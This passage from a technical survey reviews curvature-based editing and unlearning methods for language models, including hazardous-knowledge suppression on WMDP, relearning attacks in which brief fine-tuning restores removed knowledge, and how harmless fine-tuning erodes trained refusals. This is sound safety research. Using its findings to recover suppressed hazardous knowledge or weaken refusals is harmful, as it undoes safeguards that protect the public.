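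Their edit is a single Newton step. If ∇ℓ is the gradient of the deleted example's loss and H_R is the Hessian of the total loss on the remaining examples, the weights change by H_R⁻¹∇ℓ. The influence formula is almost the same, but its Hessian also includes the deleted example. In the earlier model that predicts the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, deleting the 10 gives H_R = 4 and ∇ℓ = −6, so the step is −6/4 = −1.5. This moves the weight from 4 to 2.5, exactly the retrained value, which the influence formula missed.

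The step is exact whenever the loss is quadratic, as in linear regression. For other convex losses it leaves a small error, which can still reveal the deleted data. Suppose one weight is nonzero only if a particular person's record was in the training set. Reducing that weight from 5 to 0.01 brings the model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees the 0.01 knows that the record was there. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random term to the loss during the original training to mask the leftover error.

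The amount of noise depends on how large the error could be. They prove that the slope remaining after the step is at most

4γC²/(λ²(n − 1)),

where C limits the size of each example's gradient, γ limits how fast the curvature changes, λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights and n is the number of examples. The error shrinks as the dataset grows. After m separate removals the limit on the error is m times as large, but removing all m examples in one step multiplies it by about m², because the curvature is then computed only once.

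The method worked well on a linear classifier for photographs of scenes. Accuracy fell from 88.6 to 83.3 percent, and in return the model could support more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining. Each removal was more than 250 times faster than retraining. In a separate test on handwritten digits, the examples that required the largest steps were oddly drawn, and Guo and colleagues attribute the large steps to the model memorizing those examples' details.

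### Why the guarantee doesn't cover ordinary deep networks

The scene classifier used a deep network only to turn each photograph into a list of features. That network was trained on separate public data, so nothing had to be removed from it, and the guarantee applied only to the linear layer on top. Guo and colleagues describe removal from models with non-convex losses as unsupported.

One difficulty is that retraining a deep network may end at a different minimum, whereas a convex loss with a weight penalty has only one. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) suggests that its guarantee might extend to some non-convex losses if the minimum after removal stays in the same valley and the loss is strongly convex throughout it. Either condition would be hard to check for a large language model.

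Low curvature causes a second difficulty. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, show that the distance between the edited and retrained weights is at most

(M/2) × ‖H_R⁻¹‖ × ‖θ\* − θ_R‖²,

where M limits how fast the Hessian changes, θ\* is the original weights and θ_R the retrained ones. The size of the inverse, ‖H_R⁻¹‖, is one divided by the curvature closest to zero. If one direction has a curvature of 0.0001, this factor is 10,000, and in a non-convex model it has no upper limit. *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (2024) describes the same obstacle as degenerate Hessians.

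Zhang and colleagues restore a guarantee by changing how the model is trained and edited. They keep the length of the weight vector below a limit C throughout training, use damping λ larger than the steepest curvature, and add noise to the edited weights. The distance to the retrained weights is then at most

2C(MC + λ)/(λ + λ_min),

where λ_min is the lowest curvature. But if λ_min is zero or negative, this bound is at least 2C. Two weight vectors of length C or less can never be more than 2C apart, so the original weights satisfy the same bound without any edit. In that case the noise alone provides the certificate, and the Newton step adds nothing to it. The heavy damping also removes most of the benefit of curvature, since the step treats a perfectly flat direction and the steepest one alike to within a factor of two. Zhang and colleagues do report experiments in which the method made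 it harder to detect that deleted examples had been in the training data, but those results are separate from the proof.

Other guarantees for non-convex models require knowing how fast the slope of the loss can change, because that number determines how much noise to add. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) points out that this effectively excludes modern networks, because the number is hard to compute for them. *SoK* (May 2026), a survey of unlearning, still calls non-convexity a key barrier, although it lists newer approaches that combine fine-tuning with noise.

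### K-FADE: uphill steps without a guarantee

McKinney and colleagues don't offer the guarantee and instead test the edited model's behavior. Their method, K-FADE, is for a company that wants its model to stop producing certain outputs but otherwise stay as useful as before, whereas certified removal is for people who withdraw their data, even if the model gets worse as a result.

The target set, usually called the forget set in work on unlearning, contains examples of the unwanted outputs. K-FADE divides it into as many parts as there are steps, often just one. For each part it does the following:

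1. It estimates the Gauss-Newton matrix G on the retain set, using K-FAC or EK-FAC.
2. It computes g, the average gradient of the loss on that part of the forget set.
3. It computes r = (G + λI)⁻¹g, the damped Gauss-Newton direction.
4. It moves the weights by αr/√(g·r), where α is a chosen step size.

Dividing by √(g·r) lets α set the predicted KL divergence on the retain set. With little damping, that divergence is α²/2, whatever the length of g. In the two-weight example with H = diag(100, 1) and g = (1, 1), r is (0.01, 1) and g·r is 1.01. A step size of α = 0.1 moves the weights by about (0.001, 0.0995), and the predicted KL divergence is 0.005. If g were ten times longer, the step would be the same. McKinney and colleagues found that dividing this way made several steps in a row more stable and that they no longer had to tune each one.

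They estimate the curvature on the retain set alone. Including the forget set generally made the edits less specific, probably because the curvature matrix then also limits changes to the outputs the edit targets.

The choice of loss also matters. Cross-entropy, −log p for a token with probability p, is nearly flat when the model is almost certain of the token. At p = 0.99, its slope with respect to the token's own score is only 0.01. To suppress knowledge, McKinney and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a margin loss, log((1 − p)/p), whose slope is 1 at every p. They found that the margin loss worked better, especially over many steps.

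### Suppressing hazardous knowledge

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Unlearning methods use a forget set of related documents and should lower the model's accuracy to about 25 percent, the score from guessing. McKinney and colleagues compared K-FADE with two methods that don't use curvature, applying all three to Zephyr-7B, a chat model with about 7 billion weights. RMU disrupts the model's internal activations on the forget set, and ELM trains the model toward harmless answers.

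| Method | Biology questions | Cybersecurity questions | MMLU | Fluency (out of 10) | KL divergence on unrelated instructions (× 10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 7.2 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 6.86 | 6.7 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 5.3 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 2.9 |

The three methods suppressed the knowledge about equally, but K-FADE was more specific. It changed the outputs on 30,000 unrelated instructions a little more than half as much as RMU did. K-FADE's curvature estimate used Wikipedia text and, for the cybersecurity steps, harmless documents on that subject. It used none of the 30,000 instructions, so the protection of unrelated outputs carried over to a different kind of text. K-FADE and RMU scored almost the same on MMLU, the set of exam questions.

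The suppression also generalized. The edit was computed from passages of documents, but it lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which look quite different. This is better evidence of generalization than a test on reworded examples. However, a model can also fail these questions because it can no longer write or reason about the subject at all, and some outputs from the model edited with K-FADE suggest that this happened. The model produced strings of repeated word fragments when asked how a virus enters a cell, a standard topic in school biology, and when asked to compare two short DNA sequences.

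Such failures were rare among the unrelated instructions. The worst outputs had a KL divergence above 16, and since the average was 0.029, no more than about 50 of the 30,000 can have scored that high. But the failures could be common for someone who uses the model to study biology.

RMU also produced gibberish on a small group of topics, including summaries of ordinary articles about diseases. ELM changed nearly every output slightly and became noticeably worse at programming, answering questions about simple C programs with irrelevant remarks. McKinney and colleagues recommend reading the outputs that changed most, and they consider a score no better than random guessing on WMDP a poor measure of unlearning. A low score does not show that the knowledge is gone, because brief fine-tuning brings most of it back.

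### Comparison with a model that never saw the data

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, tests whether an edited model matches a retrained one. It uses questions and answers about invented authors, so a model can learn about them only from the benchmark. This avoids the problem Sindlinger and colleagues had, where a model retrained without the obvious sentences could still state many of the facts. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the invented authors, edit it to forget 5 or 10 percent of them, and compare it with a model fine-tuned only on the rest.

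The main score, forget quality, is computed from a truth ratio for each question about a forgotten author. The ratio is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of the right one, adjusted for length. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distributions of these ratios in the edited and retrained models. Forget quality is the test's p-value, so a score near 1 means the test detected almost no difference.

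The table gives results for Llama-2-7b with 10 percent of the authors forgotten. SimNPO is a leading method that doesn't use curvature, and SOUL is an earlier second-order method. The last three columns show the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, from 0 to 1.

| Method | Forget quality | Forgotten authors | Retained authors | Real authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
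| SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| SOUL | less than 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| K-FADE, one step | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

K-FADE matched the retrained model on the main score far better than the other methods did. But it damaged the model's knowledge of the authors it was supposed to keep. For those authors, overlap with the correct answers fell to 0.52, compared with 0.98 for the retrained model. A gap in the retain set can't explain this, because the retain set consisted of those same authors. The step may have been too long for the quadratic approximation, or K-FAC may have underestimated some curvature. Or each author may contribute so little to the average that the directions storing that author's details looked almost flat.

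Forget quality also measures only one aspect of behavior. When asked what genre a forgotten author writes in, the retrained model gave a fluent wrong answer, "horror", while K-FADE's model repeated pieces of the author's name. In other cases K-FADE's model invented a plausible answer, as the retrained model did, but anyone who saw the garbled replies could guess that somebody had edited the model. McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that their edits make outputs on forgotten subjects much less fluent.

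The choice of step size probably makes the method look better than it is. The table shows its results at whichever step size, from a range tried, gave the best combination of forget quality and general usefulness, whereas SimNPO and SOUL ran with their default settings. Computing forget quality requires a retrained model, so someone editing a model to avoid retraining could not choose the step size this way. TOFU also measures forgetting on the forget set's own questions, so it tests similarity to retraining, not generalization to new questions.

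### What a diagonal estimate leaves out

*SOUL* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported much better results for its method, which takes many small steps that raise the loss on the forget set and lower it on the retain set. The method divides each weight's step by an estimate of the loss's curvature with respect to that weight. Unlike K-FADE, it ignores interactions between weights. On TOFU, one version reduced accuracy on forgotten authors to 10.25 percent, compared with 72.75 percent for the same losses without curvature. It also received a perfect score for forget quality.

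Jia and colleagues defined forget quality differently from TOFU. Their score rises as the edited model's truth ratios on the forgotten authors diverge from those on the retained authors, while TOFU's original score rises as the edited model becomes more like the retrained one. A model that answers every question about a forgotten author with a row of brackets, as SOUL's did in one example, can get the maximum score on Jia and colleagues' measure and almost zero on TOFU's. The retrained model's answers still overlap with the correct ones by 0.41, presumably because it guesses common words, so an overlap of 0.02 is a sign of tampering.

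SOUL's replies were garbled partly because its loss rewards any output except the original answer. When Jia and colleagues instead trained the model to decline, it replied, "That's outside my area of expertise." Curvature helped less with that objective, reducing accuracy on the forgotten authors from 37 to 28.75 percent.

SOUL and K-FADE differ in too many ways for comparing them to isolate the effect of the curvature estimate. McKinney and colleagues tested that effect by changing only the matrix in K-FADE, using a smaller model, Phi-1.5, and a single step. With a diagonal matrix, the edit could reach a high forget quality, but it changed the retained outputs much more than K-FAC did and made the model much less useful. K-FAC and EK-FAC performed about equally. This is good evidence that interactions between weights matter for removal, as Singh and Alistarh found for pruning.

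Jia and colleagues also tried a single influence-function step on TOFU and found that it did not make the model forget enough, whereas K-FADE's single step did well. K-FADE's fuller matrix and tuned step size may explain the difference, but nobody has tested the two methods with everything else equal.

### Deleting the flat directions

Language models sometimes recite long passages from their training data word for word. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues) reduces this recitation without specifying which passages to forget. It deletes the weights' components along low-curvature directions, which it treats as the place where memorized text is stored, whereas CrispEdit and K-FADE use those directions to make their edits.

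The reasoning depends on the difference between the curvature of the loss for one example and the average over many. Suppose each of 1,000 memorized passages depends on its own weight direction, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the others. The average curvature in each of these directions is 0.1. A direction that every passage uses, with a curvature of only 1 for each, has an average curvature of 1, which is ten times higher. Moving the weights by one unit in a single passage's direction raises the average loss by 0.05 but the loss on that passage by 50.

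Like CrispEdit, the edit uses K-FAC to pair input directions with output directions, but it rotates the weight matrix instead of a gradient. It keeps the pairings with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, sets the rest to zero and rotates the matrix back. Suppose the pairings have curvatures of 100, 1, 1 and 0.01, as in the earlier CrispEdit example, and the rotated weights are [[3, 2], [1, 4]]. With a share of 60 percent, the edit leaves [[3, 0], [0, 0]] before it rotates the matrix back. CrispEdit's filter instead allowed changes everywhere except in that first entry.

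Merullo and colleagues applied this to two weight matrices in each of three layers of OLMo-2 7B, whose training data is public. They compared it with BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorized text to learn which individual weights to switch off, and with an edit that deletes the matrices' smallest singular values without using curvature. The table shows how often each model recited a passage exactly. The first set of passages came from the training data, and the second contained historical quotations that none of the methods had used.

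| Method | Training passages | Historical quotations | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature-based deletion | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular-value deletion | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

BalancedSubnet suppressed recitation of new passages from the same source as its examples, but the model still recited most of the quotations. The curvature-based edit suppressed both, so it comes closer to removing the behavior itself. If near-exact copies are included, the model still recited 23.8 percent of the quotations after this edit, compared with 79 percent after BalancedSubnet.

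Merullo and colleagues used labeled memorized passages to choose among different layers and shares of curvature for the edit. The quotations played no part in that choice, so the result on them is still a fair test of generalization. But the method in this form did need some examples of what to remove.

It is also unclear how much the curvature contributed. In the 7-billion-weight model, deleting small singular values, which requires no curvature estimate, worked nearly as well. The difference was larger in a 1-billion-weight version, where exact recitation of the quotations fell to 27.7 percent with curvature and 39.6 percent without it. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two methods may delete similar directions, since a trained layer may be most sensitive to the inputs it receives most often.

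An image classifier with 86 million weights provides stronger evidence for using curvature. Ten percent of its training images had random labels, which it could learn only by memorizing them. Before the edit, the model gave the memorized label for 81.6 percent of these images and the true label for 10.5 percent. The curvature-based edit changed these figures to 3.5 and 66.5 percent, and accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. Singular-value deletion removed as many memorized labels, but the model then gave the true label for only 58.9 percent of the images, and accuracy on new images rose by less than a point. Neither edit used information about which labels were wrong, so the classifier must already have contained much of what it needed to recognize these images correctly.

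### What else the flat directions carry

The deletion also unintentionally damaged other abilities of the language model. The model kept 95 to 106 percent of its original scores on logical reasoning tests and 93 to 99 percent on questions whose answers were in an accompanying text. It kept 74 to 86 percent on questions it had to answer from memory, and only 66 to 74 percent on arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, its score fell from 67.5 to 44.7 percent. After BalancedSubnet, which left more of the quotations in place, it still scored 61.0 percent. Perplexity was similar after both edits, so it did not reveal this difference.

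The damage to arithmetic was narrow. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original and reached the same final sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. On one benchmark, its score on difficult computer science questions did not change, while its score on mathematics questions fell by a third. Merullo and colleagues cannot say whether the model had memorized its arithmetic or calculates it with a precise mechanism that few other tasks use. In either case, the weights involved could have little effect on the curvature of the loss when it is averaged over many examples.

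Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. On the rarest type of relation tested, between companies and their chief executives, it fell by 78 percent relative to the original model, while accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed. The frequency ranking relies on a rough estimate taken from an earlier model, so this pattern is suggestive and not a precise measurement.

An edit constrained by average curvature can still move the weights freely in flat directions, and these results suggest that some of those directions hold arithmetic and rare facts. The edit could damage both while the formula predicts almost no harm. Collecting more of the same text would not fix this, because the averages would stay about the same.

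Edited models' arithmetic scores are evidence against the strongest version of this worry. CrispEdit's 3,000 edits did not lower Llama-3-8B-Instruct's GSM8K score, whereas fine-tuning without the curvature filter lowered it sharply, so protecting the steep directions evidently protected arithmetic too. One likely reason this result differs from Merullo and colleagues' is that they deleted everything in the flat part of each matrix, while CrispEdit moves the weights only where the new facts require it. A gradient computed from questions about people and places may barely move the weights in the directions that arithmetic uses.

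Facts are more likely to share directions with other facts, and the evidence for the concern is stronger here. CrispEdit changed many facts about similar subjects, and K-FADE removed much of the model's knowledge about the retained authors. Neither result proves that low average curvature was the cause, since too large a step or an error in K-FAC could have caused the same damage. An editor could test this by fitting a second curvature matrix G to the rare facts or arithmetic problems alone and computing ½δᵀGδ before applying the edit δ. If this predicted the damage that the average matrix had missed, the editor could limit the predicted damage to each ability separately.

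## Do the changes survive further training?

People often keep training a model after editing it, which may undo even an edit that removed a behavior cleanly. A company might correct a fact in a base model, then fine-tune copies for different customers and want the correction to survive. It would also want the fine-tuning to erase any falsehood that somebody had planted in the base model.

Researchers have tested whether changes made by four second-order methods (ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and K-FADE) survive further training. Much of the other evidence comes from unlearning methods that use only first derivatives, so it applies to second-order edits by analogy.

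### Edited facts after fine-tuning

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited language models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights and then fine-tuned them on data unrelated to the edits. They tested 254 configurations, varying the model, dataset, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The editing methods were MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND. MEND trains a separate network to convert gradients into weight changes and is not second-order. The fine-tuning mostly used multiple-choice questions about common sense, and it either changed all the weights or trained small added matrices, as LoRA and its variant DoRA do.

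After further training, the success rate of MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits on zsRE questions fell by an average of about 16 percent in GPT-J, 41 percent in GPT-2 XL and 40 percent in Llama-2-7B. These are relative losses, so a 40 percent loss would reduce a success rate of 90 percent to 54 percent. The averages combine very different outcomes, as the results for 10,000 edits show.

| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After training all weights |
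|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 96.6% | 66.5% | 89.4% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 89.8% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 62.6% | 20.3% | 63.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 62.3% | 25.8% | 22.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 48.6% | 48.6% | 14.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, AlphaEdit | 84.3% | 46.0% | 24.4% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that training all the weights erases more edits than LoRA or DoRA. On zsRE, this is true on average only because of the Llama-2-7B results. In GPT-J, training all the weights harmed the edits much less than LoRA did.

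Some edits survived further training intact, and some improved. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL, further training of all the weights raised the success rate from 77.9 to 81.2 percent. Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits in the same batch can interfere with one another, so erasing one may allow another to work. On CounterFact, GPT-J's success rate often barely fell, but that dataset measures success by comparing two probabilities, so an edit can weaken without lowering the rate.

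AlphaEdit's edits decayed faster than MEMIT's in many settings. With 100 edits to Llama-2-7B, LoRA fine-tuning lowered MEMIT's success rate from 86.0 to 76.3 percent and AlphaEdit's from 93.3 to 58.0 percent. One exception was GPT-2 XL with 10,000 edits, where LoRA lowered MEMIT's success rate by 42 points and AlphaEdit's by 37.

The content of the later training mattered too. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. In five of six comparisons, fewer edits survived this training than survived training on the common-sense questions. For GPT-J with 100 MEMIT edits, the success rate was 75.6 percent after HotpotQA training and 89.9 percent after common-sense training.

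When fine-tuning erased an edit, the old answer did not always return. One edit changed the model's answer for where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning the model answered "London". Fine-tuning also changed the models' internal activations far more than editing had, in directions almost unrelated to the edit. In a small sample, the edits that survived had changed the activations more than those that disappeared, which suggests that stronger edits last longer.

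Cheng and colleagues' most prominent figure, that 25 percent of AlphaEdit's successful edits in GPT-J failed after LoRA, should be treated with caution. The success rate in that setting fell from 89.8 to 50.0 percent. If the 25 percent figure and the success rate define success in the same way, at least 44 percent of the successful edits must have failed.

Cheng and colleagues report that training only the edited layers, or only the other layers, erased more edits than training all of them, but this surprising result may be an error. For Llama-2-7B with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to CounterFact facts, they give success rates of 57.8 percent after training only the edited layers, 60.3 percent after training only the others, and 90.6 percent after training all layers. Elsewhere in the paper, Llama-2-7B scores between 48.6 and 56.9 percent after training all layers, and 90.6 percent is a score for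 GPT-2 XL. If the 90.6 percent in the comparison came from the wrong model, training all layers erased at least as many edits as training some of them.

### Original facts are sturdier than edited ones

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget facts it learned in its original training. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared this with the forgetting of edited facts in GPT-2 XL. They changed 50 facts that the model knew well and tracked 100 others that they left alone. They then trained the edited models on web text, on other facts, on classifying film reviews or on following instructions.

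About 80 percent of the original facts remained after editing, and that share stayed about the same after each kind of later training. Retention of the edited facts started at 100 percent but in most cases fell further than retention of the original ones. Edits made with ROME and MEMIT, the second-order methods in the comparison, survived least often after three of the four kinds of training. After training on other facts, however, ROME's edits survived most often. Edits made with MALMEN, which trains a separate network to propose them, came closest to lasting as well as the original facts. A smaller experiment on Llama-3-8B gave similar results.

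The comparison favors the original facts somewhat. Wen and Zhang chose facts for which the model's first choice was far ahead of the alternatives, but stopped each edit once its loss fell below a threshold, so an edited fact may have started with a smaller lead. Original facts may also have support elsewhere in the network, which an edit to one layer lacks. Sindlinger and colleagues found, for example, that a model could learn many facts without the sentences that stated them most directly.

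Wen and Zhang also found that edits lasted longer when later training did not change the edited layer. When they trained only the layers after layer 40 of GPT-2 XL's 48, edited facts survived just as well as original ones. When they trained five consecutive layers, the fewest edits survived if those layers were centered on the edited one. We would expect this if training erases an edit by changing the weights that were edited, and it is another reason to doubt Cheng and colleagues' result on layers.

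### Suppressed knowledge comes back

A small amount of fine-tuning largely reversed K-FADE's effect. McKinney and colleagues, who invented the method, fine-tuned the edited Zephyr-7B for 200 steps with eight examples per step, and the model regained nearly all the accuracy it had lost on hazardous biology questions. The same happened with RMU and ELM, the two methods that don't use curvature.

How much of the removed knowledge returned depended on the training data. Training on Wikipedia text restored the RMU and ELM models to their original accuracy but reversed less of K-FADE's edit. Training on biology papers undid K-FADE's edit too, even though the papers did not contain the hazardous material.

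McKinney and colleagues then added the stored K-FADE update to the fine-tuned models. This lowered accuracy on the biology questions again, even in models whose later training had included some of the hazardous documents. The update recovered only part of the original effect, but more than the stored RMU and ELM updates did.

Xu and colleagues saw similar recovery with first-order methods. In Yi-6B, a language model with 6 billion weights, one method lowered accuracy on the forgotten text from 78.9 percent to between 66.2 and 71.0 percent, depending on the learning rate. One training pass over that text raised accuracy back to about 77 percent. Training on retained or unrelated text also restored knowledge, but more slowly. When unlearning had damaged the whole model, changing the prompt did not recover the knowledge, but further training sometimes did. A model's weights can therefore retain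 most of the seemingly forgotten knowledge even when prompts fail to recover it.

Comparison with a model retrained without the text can show how much of such a recovery is only new learning, because that model has nothing to recover. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on TOFU's invented authors. The table gives its results for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much of the forgotten answers the model can reproduce.

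| Model | Before later training | After retained data | After forgotten data | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the authors | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |
| FRP | 0.093 | 0.127 | 0.132 | 0.195 |

NPO trains the model to make the forgotten answers less likely, and FRP is Chen and colleagues' own pruning method. None of these methods is second-order. The same later training barely raised the retrained model's score but raised the RMU model's to 0.755, so most of that increase must have come from knowledge that RMU had left in the weights.

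### What predicts recovery

Xu and colleagues suggest that durable unlearning requires large weight changes. If so, the distance between the original and unlearned weights should predict how well the unlearning lasts. Chen and colleagues argue that the location of the changes matters more. A weight's gradient is proportional to its input, so further training does not move weights whose inputs are never active on the new data.

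FRAG predicts whether unlearning will survive further training without running that training. It uses each weight's size and the activity of its input to estimate how much more important the weight is for the forgotten data than for the retained data. It then checks whether the unlearning method concentrated its changes on the weights that matter more for the forgotten data. Methods that mainly changed weights needed for the retained data get lower scores.

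Across 30 unlearned models, FRAG had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of forgotten knowledge that returned, compared with −0.36 for distance. When Chen and colleagues left out the models made with their own pruning method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. FRAG mostly separates pruning, which makes large changes to selected weights, from methods that change nearly every weight slightly. It is much less useful for ranking methods within the second group, which is where second-order edits usually belong.

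Selecting weights in this way also lowered general usefulness. In the 3-billion-weight model, FRP scored 0.555 on this measure, compared with 0.658 for the retrained model.

### The dispute over flat directions

A second-order edit moves the weights most in low-curvature directions, and researchers disagree about how well changes in those directions last. AlphaEdit stores facts in directions that ordinary text hardly uses, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that this makes its edits fragile. They argue that later training can overwrite the facts because changes in those directions barely affect the loss on the new training data.

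Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran forgotten text through Llama-3.1-8B and found the directions in which its activations varied most and least. Unlearning mainly changed activations along the high-variance directions. Later training often reversed more than 90 percent of those changes, but much less of the change along low-variance directions.

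They estimate that T steps of later training reverse this share of a change:

1 − exp(−cσ²T).

σ² is the variance of the activations along the direction, and c is a constant that includes factors such as the learning rate. If cT = 1, training reverses 98 percent of the change in a direction with σ² = 4, but only 4 percent in a direction with σ² = 0.04. Reversing 98 percent in the second direction would take 100 times as many steps as in the first.

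We can derive such a formula for a single linear layer. Let W₀ be the original weights and W the edited ones, and suppose that later training minimizes the average of ½‖(W − W₀)a‖² over inputs a. The gradient is (W − W₀)Σ, where Σ is the average of aaᵀ. Along an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue σ², each small step removes a share of the remaining change proportional to σ², so the change shrinks as exp(−cσ²T).

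For a deep network, the formula is an approximation. Xiao and colleagues assume that activations respond linearly to small weight changes and that the later training data has the same high-variance directions as the forgotten text. The second assumption is reasonable when someone is trying to recover the forgotten text, but less so when a company trains the model on something else.

They tested this by training the model on 80 percent of the forgotten material and measuring how much of the other 20 percent it recovered. This design makes it harder to mistake new learning for recovery. The table shows accuracy on held-out cybersecurity questions, on which the original model scored 57.6 percent.

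| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MLP Breaking pushes a layer's outputs away from their original values. CIR removes the most common components from the gradient, much as CrispEdit's filter removes steep ones. MCU, which Xiao and colleagues added, removes the high-variance directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. Removing the same number of random directions instead left accuracy at 37.6 percent after later training, so the benefit depends on which directions MCU removes. Without CIR, adding MCU to RMU lowered accuracy after later training only from 54.6 to 53.9 percent.

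These methods are not second-order edits, and σ² measures variation in activations, not the curvature of the loss. In the linear example, though, Σ is the input matrix A from K-FAC, computed on the later training data, so its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the later loss.

This suggests a way to reconcile the two arguments, although none of these papers tests it directly. Whether an edit survives should depend on the slope and curvature of the later training loss, not of the loss used to compute the edit. If the later loss is flat along a direction, overwriting an edit there doesn't increase that loss, as Cheng and colleagues argue. But the gradient along that direction is also small, so training does little to move the weights there.

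The earlier edit (0.0099, 0.990), which used a retain-set curvature of diag(100, 1), and the plain gradient step (0.5, 0.5) each raise the target score by one unit. Suppose the loss in later training has its minimum at the original weights, and this training multiplies the change in each direction by exp(−0.05h), where h is the later loss's curvature in that direction.

How much of the second-order edit survives further training depends on the curvature of the later loss. If the later loss has the same curvature as the retain set, the edit keeps 94 percent of its effect. If the later curvature is diag(1, 100), it keeps 1.6 percent. The plain step keeps 48 percent in both cases. If the later loss has its minimum elsewhere, training also moves the weights toward that minimum, which could weaken or strengthen an edit.

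Several results fit this account. McKinney and colleagues estimated K-FADE's curvature partly on Wikipedia text, and the edit held up best when later training also used Wikipedia text. Training on biology papers, which probably depend more on the directions K-FADE had changed, undid the edit. Training on HotpotQA, which mentions many people and places, erased more edited facts than training on common-sense questions did. Chen and colleagues' argument about inactive inputs covers the special case where the later loss has zero gradient for some weights.

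Other results fit less well. Training on common-sense questions erased many of AlphaEdit's edits, even though such questions should make little use of the directions in which AlphaEdit stores facts. ROME's edits survived best after training on other facts, although that might seem the kind of training most likely to disturb them.

One reason could be that AlphaEdit finds its unused directions from a sample of text, and later data may use some of them. Adam can make this worse, because it rescales gradients so that even a small one can produce a step of nearly normal size.

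Training can also disable a fact edit without changing the edited weights. ROME and MEMIT tie each edit to the subject's key, which may shift if training changes earlier layers. Suppose the key in the two-input example moves from (1, 1) to (1, 0.7). The second-order edit's effect falls from 1 to 0.70, while the plain step's effect falls only to 0.85, because the second-order edit relies mostly on the rarely used input. This kind of loss would not show up in the curvature of the edited layer alone.

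Researchers could test this explanation by measuring the slope and curvature of the further-training loss along many edits before that training starts, then checking whether these measurements predict which edits survive.

### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken these refusals. Two papers from 2026 use curvature to study why, although the refusals do not come from second-order edits. One describes safety behavior as lying in a few sharp directions, while the other finds that safety training makes the loss much flatter.

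In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) used gradients on 100 safe responses to estimate curvature in language models with 1.7 and 3 billion weights. A few directions accounted for most of the curvature. They then fine-tuned the models on seven datasets and computed δᵀFδ for each weight change δ, where F is the Fisher matrix for safe responses. The quadratic approximation predicts damage equal to half this value.

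When the researchers trained all the weights, this overlap was generally higher for the datasets that made the models more harmful. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the larger model rose from 1.11 to between 1.38 and 1.77 after training on ordinary data, and to 3.65 after training on bad medical advice. One set of ordinary instructions, which the researchers had selected for gradients similar to those of harmful data, raised harmfulness to 3.70 but did not have a clearly higher overlap. With LoRA, overlap was not clearly related to harm. The calculation also requires the fine-tuned weights, so researchers can use it to predict damage before a safety test but not before training.

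Springer and colleagues also explain how training might damage refusals even if its first step avoids the sensitive directions. Suppose refusals depend only on a weight a, with curvature λ, and the new task has the loss b + kab. At a = b = 0, the task's gradient has no component along a. As training lowers b, however, a slope along a appears. After a short time t, b is about −t and a is about kt²/2. The damage to refusals is then

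½λa² = λk²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this law for the early part of training, under conditions that include this kind of coupling. They did not measure the coupling or check the fourth-power growth, so their experiments support the link between overlap and harm but not the law. A filter that removed the *a* component at every step, as CrispEdit's does with steep directions, would prevent the drift in this example, but checking only the first gradient would not.

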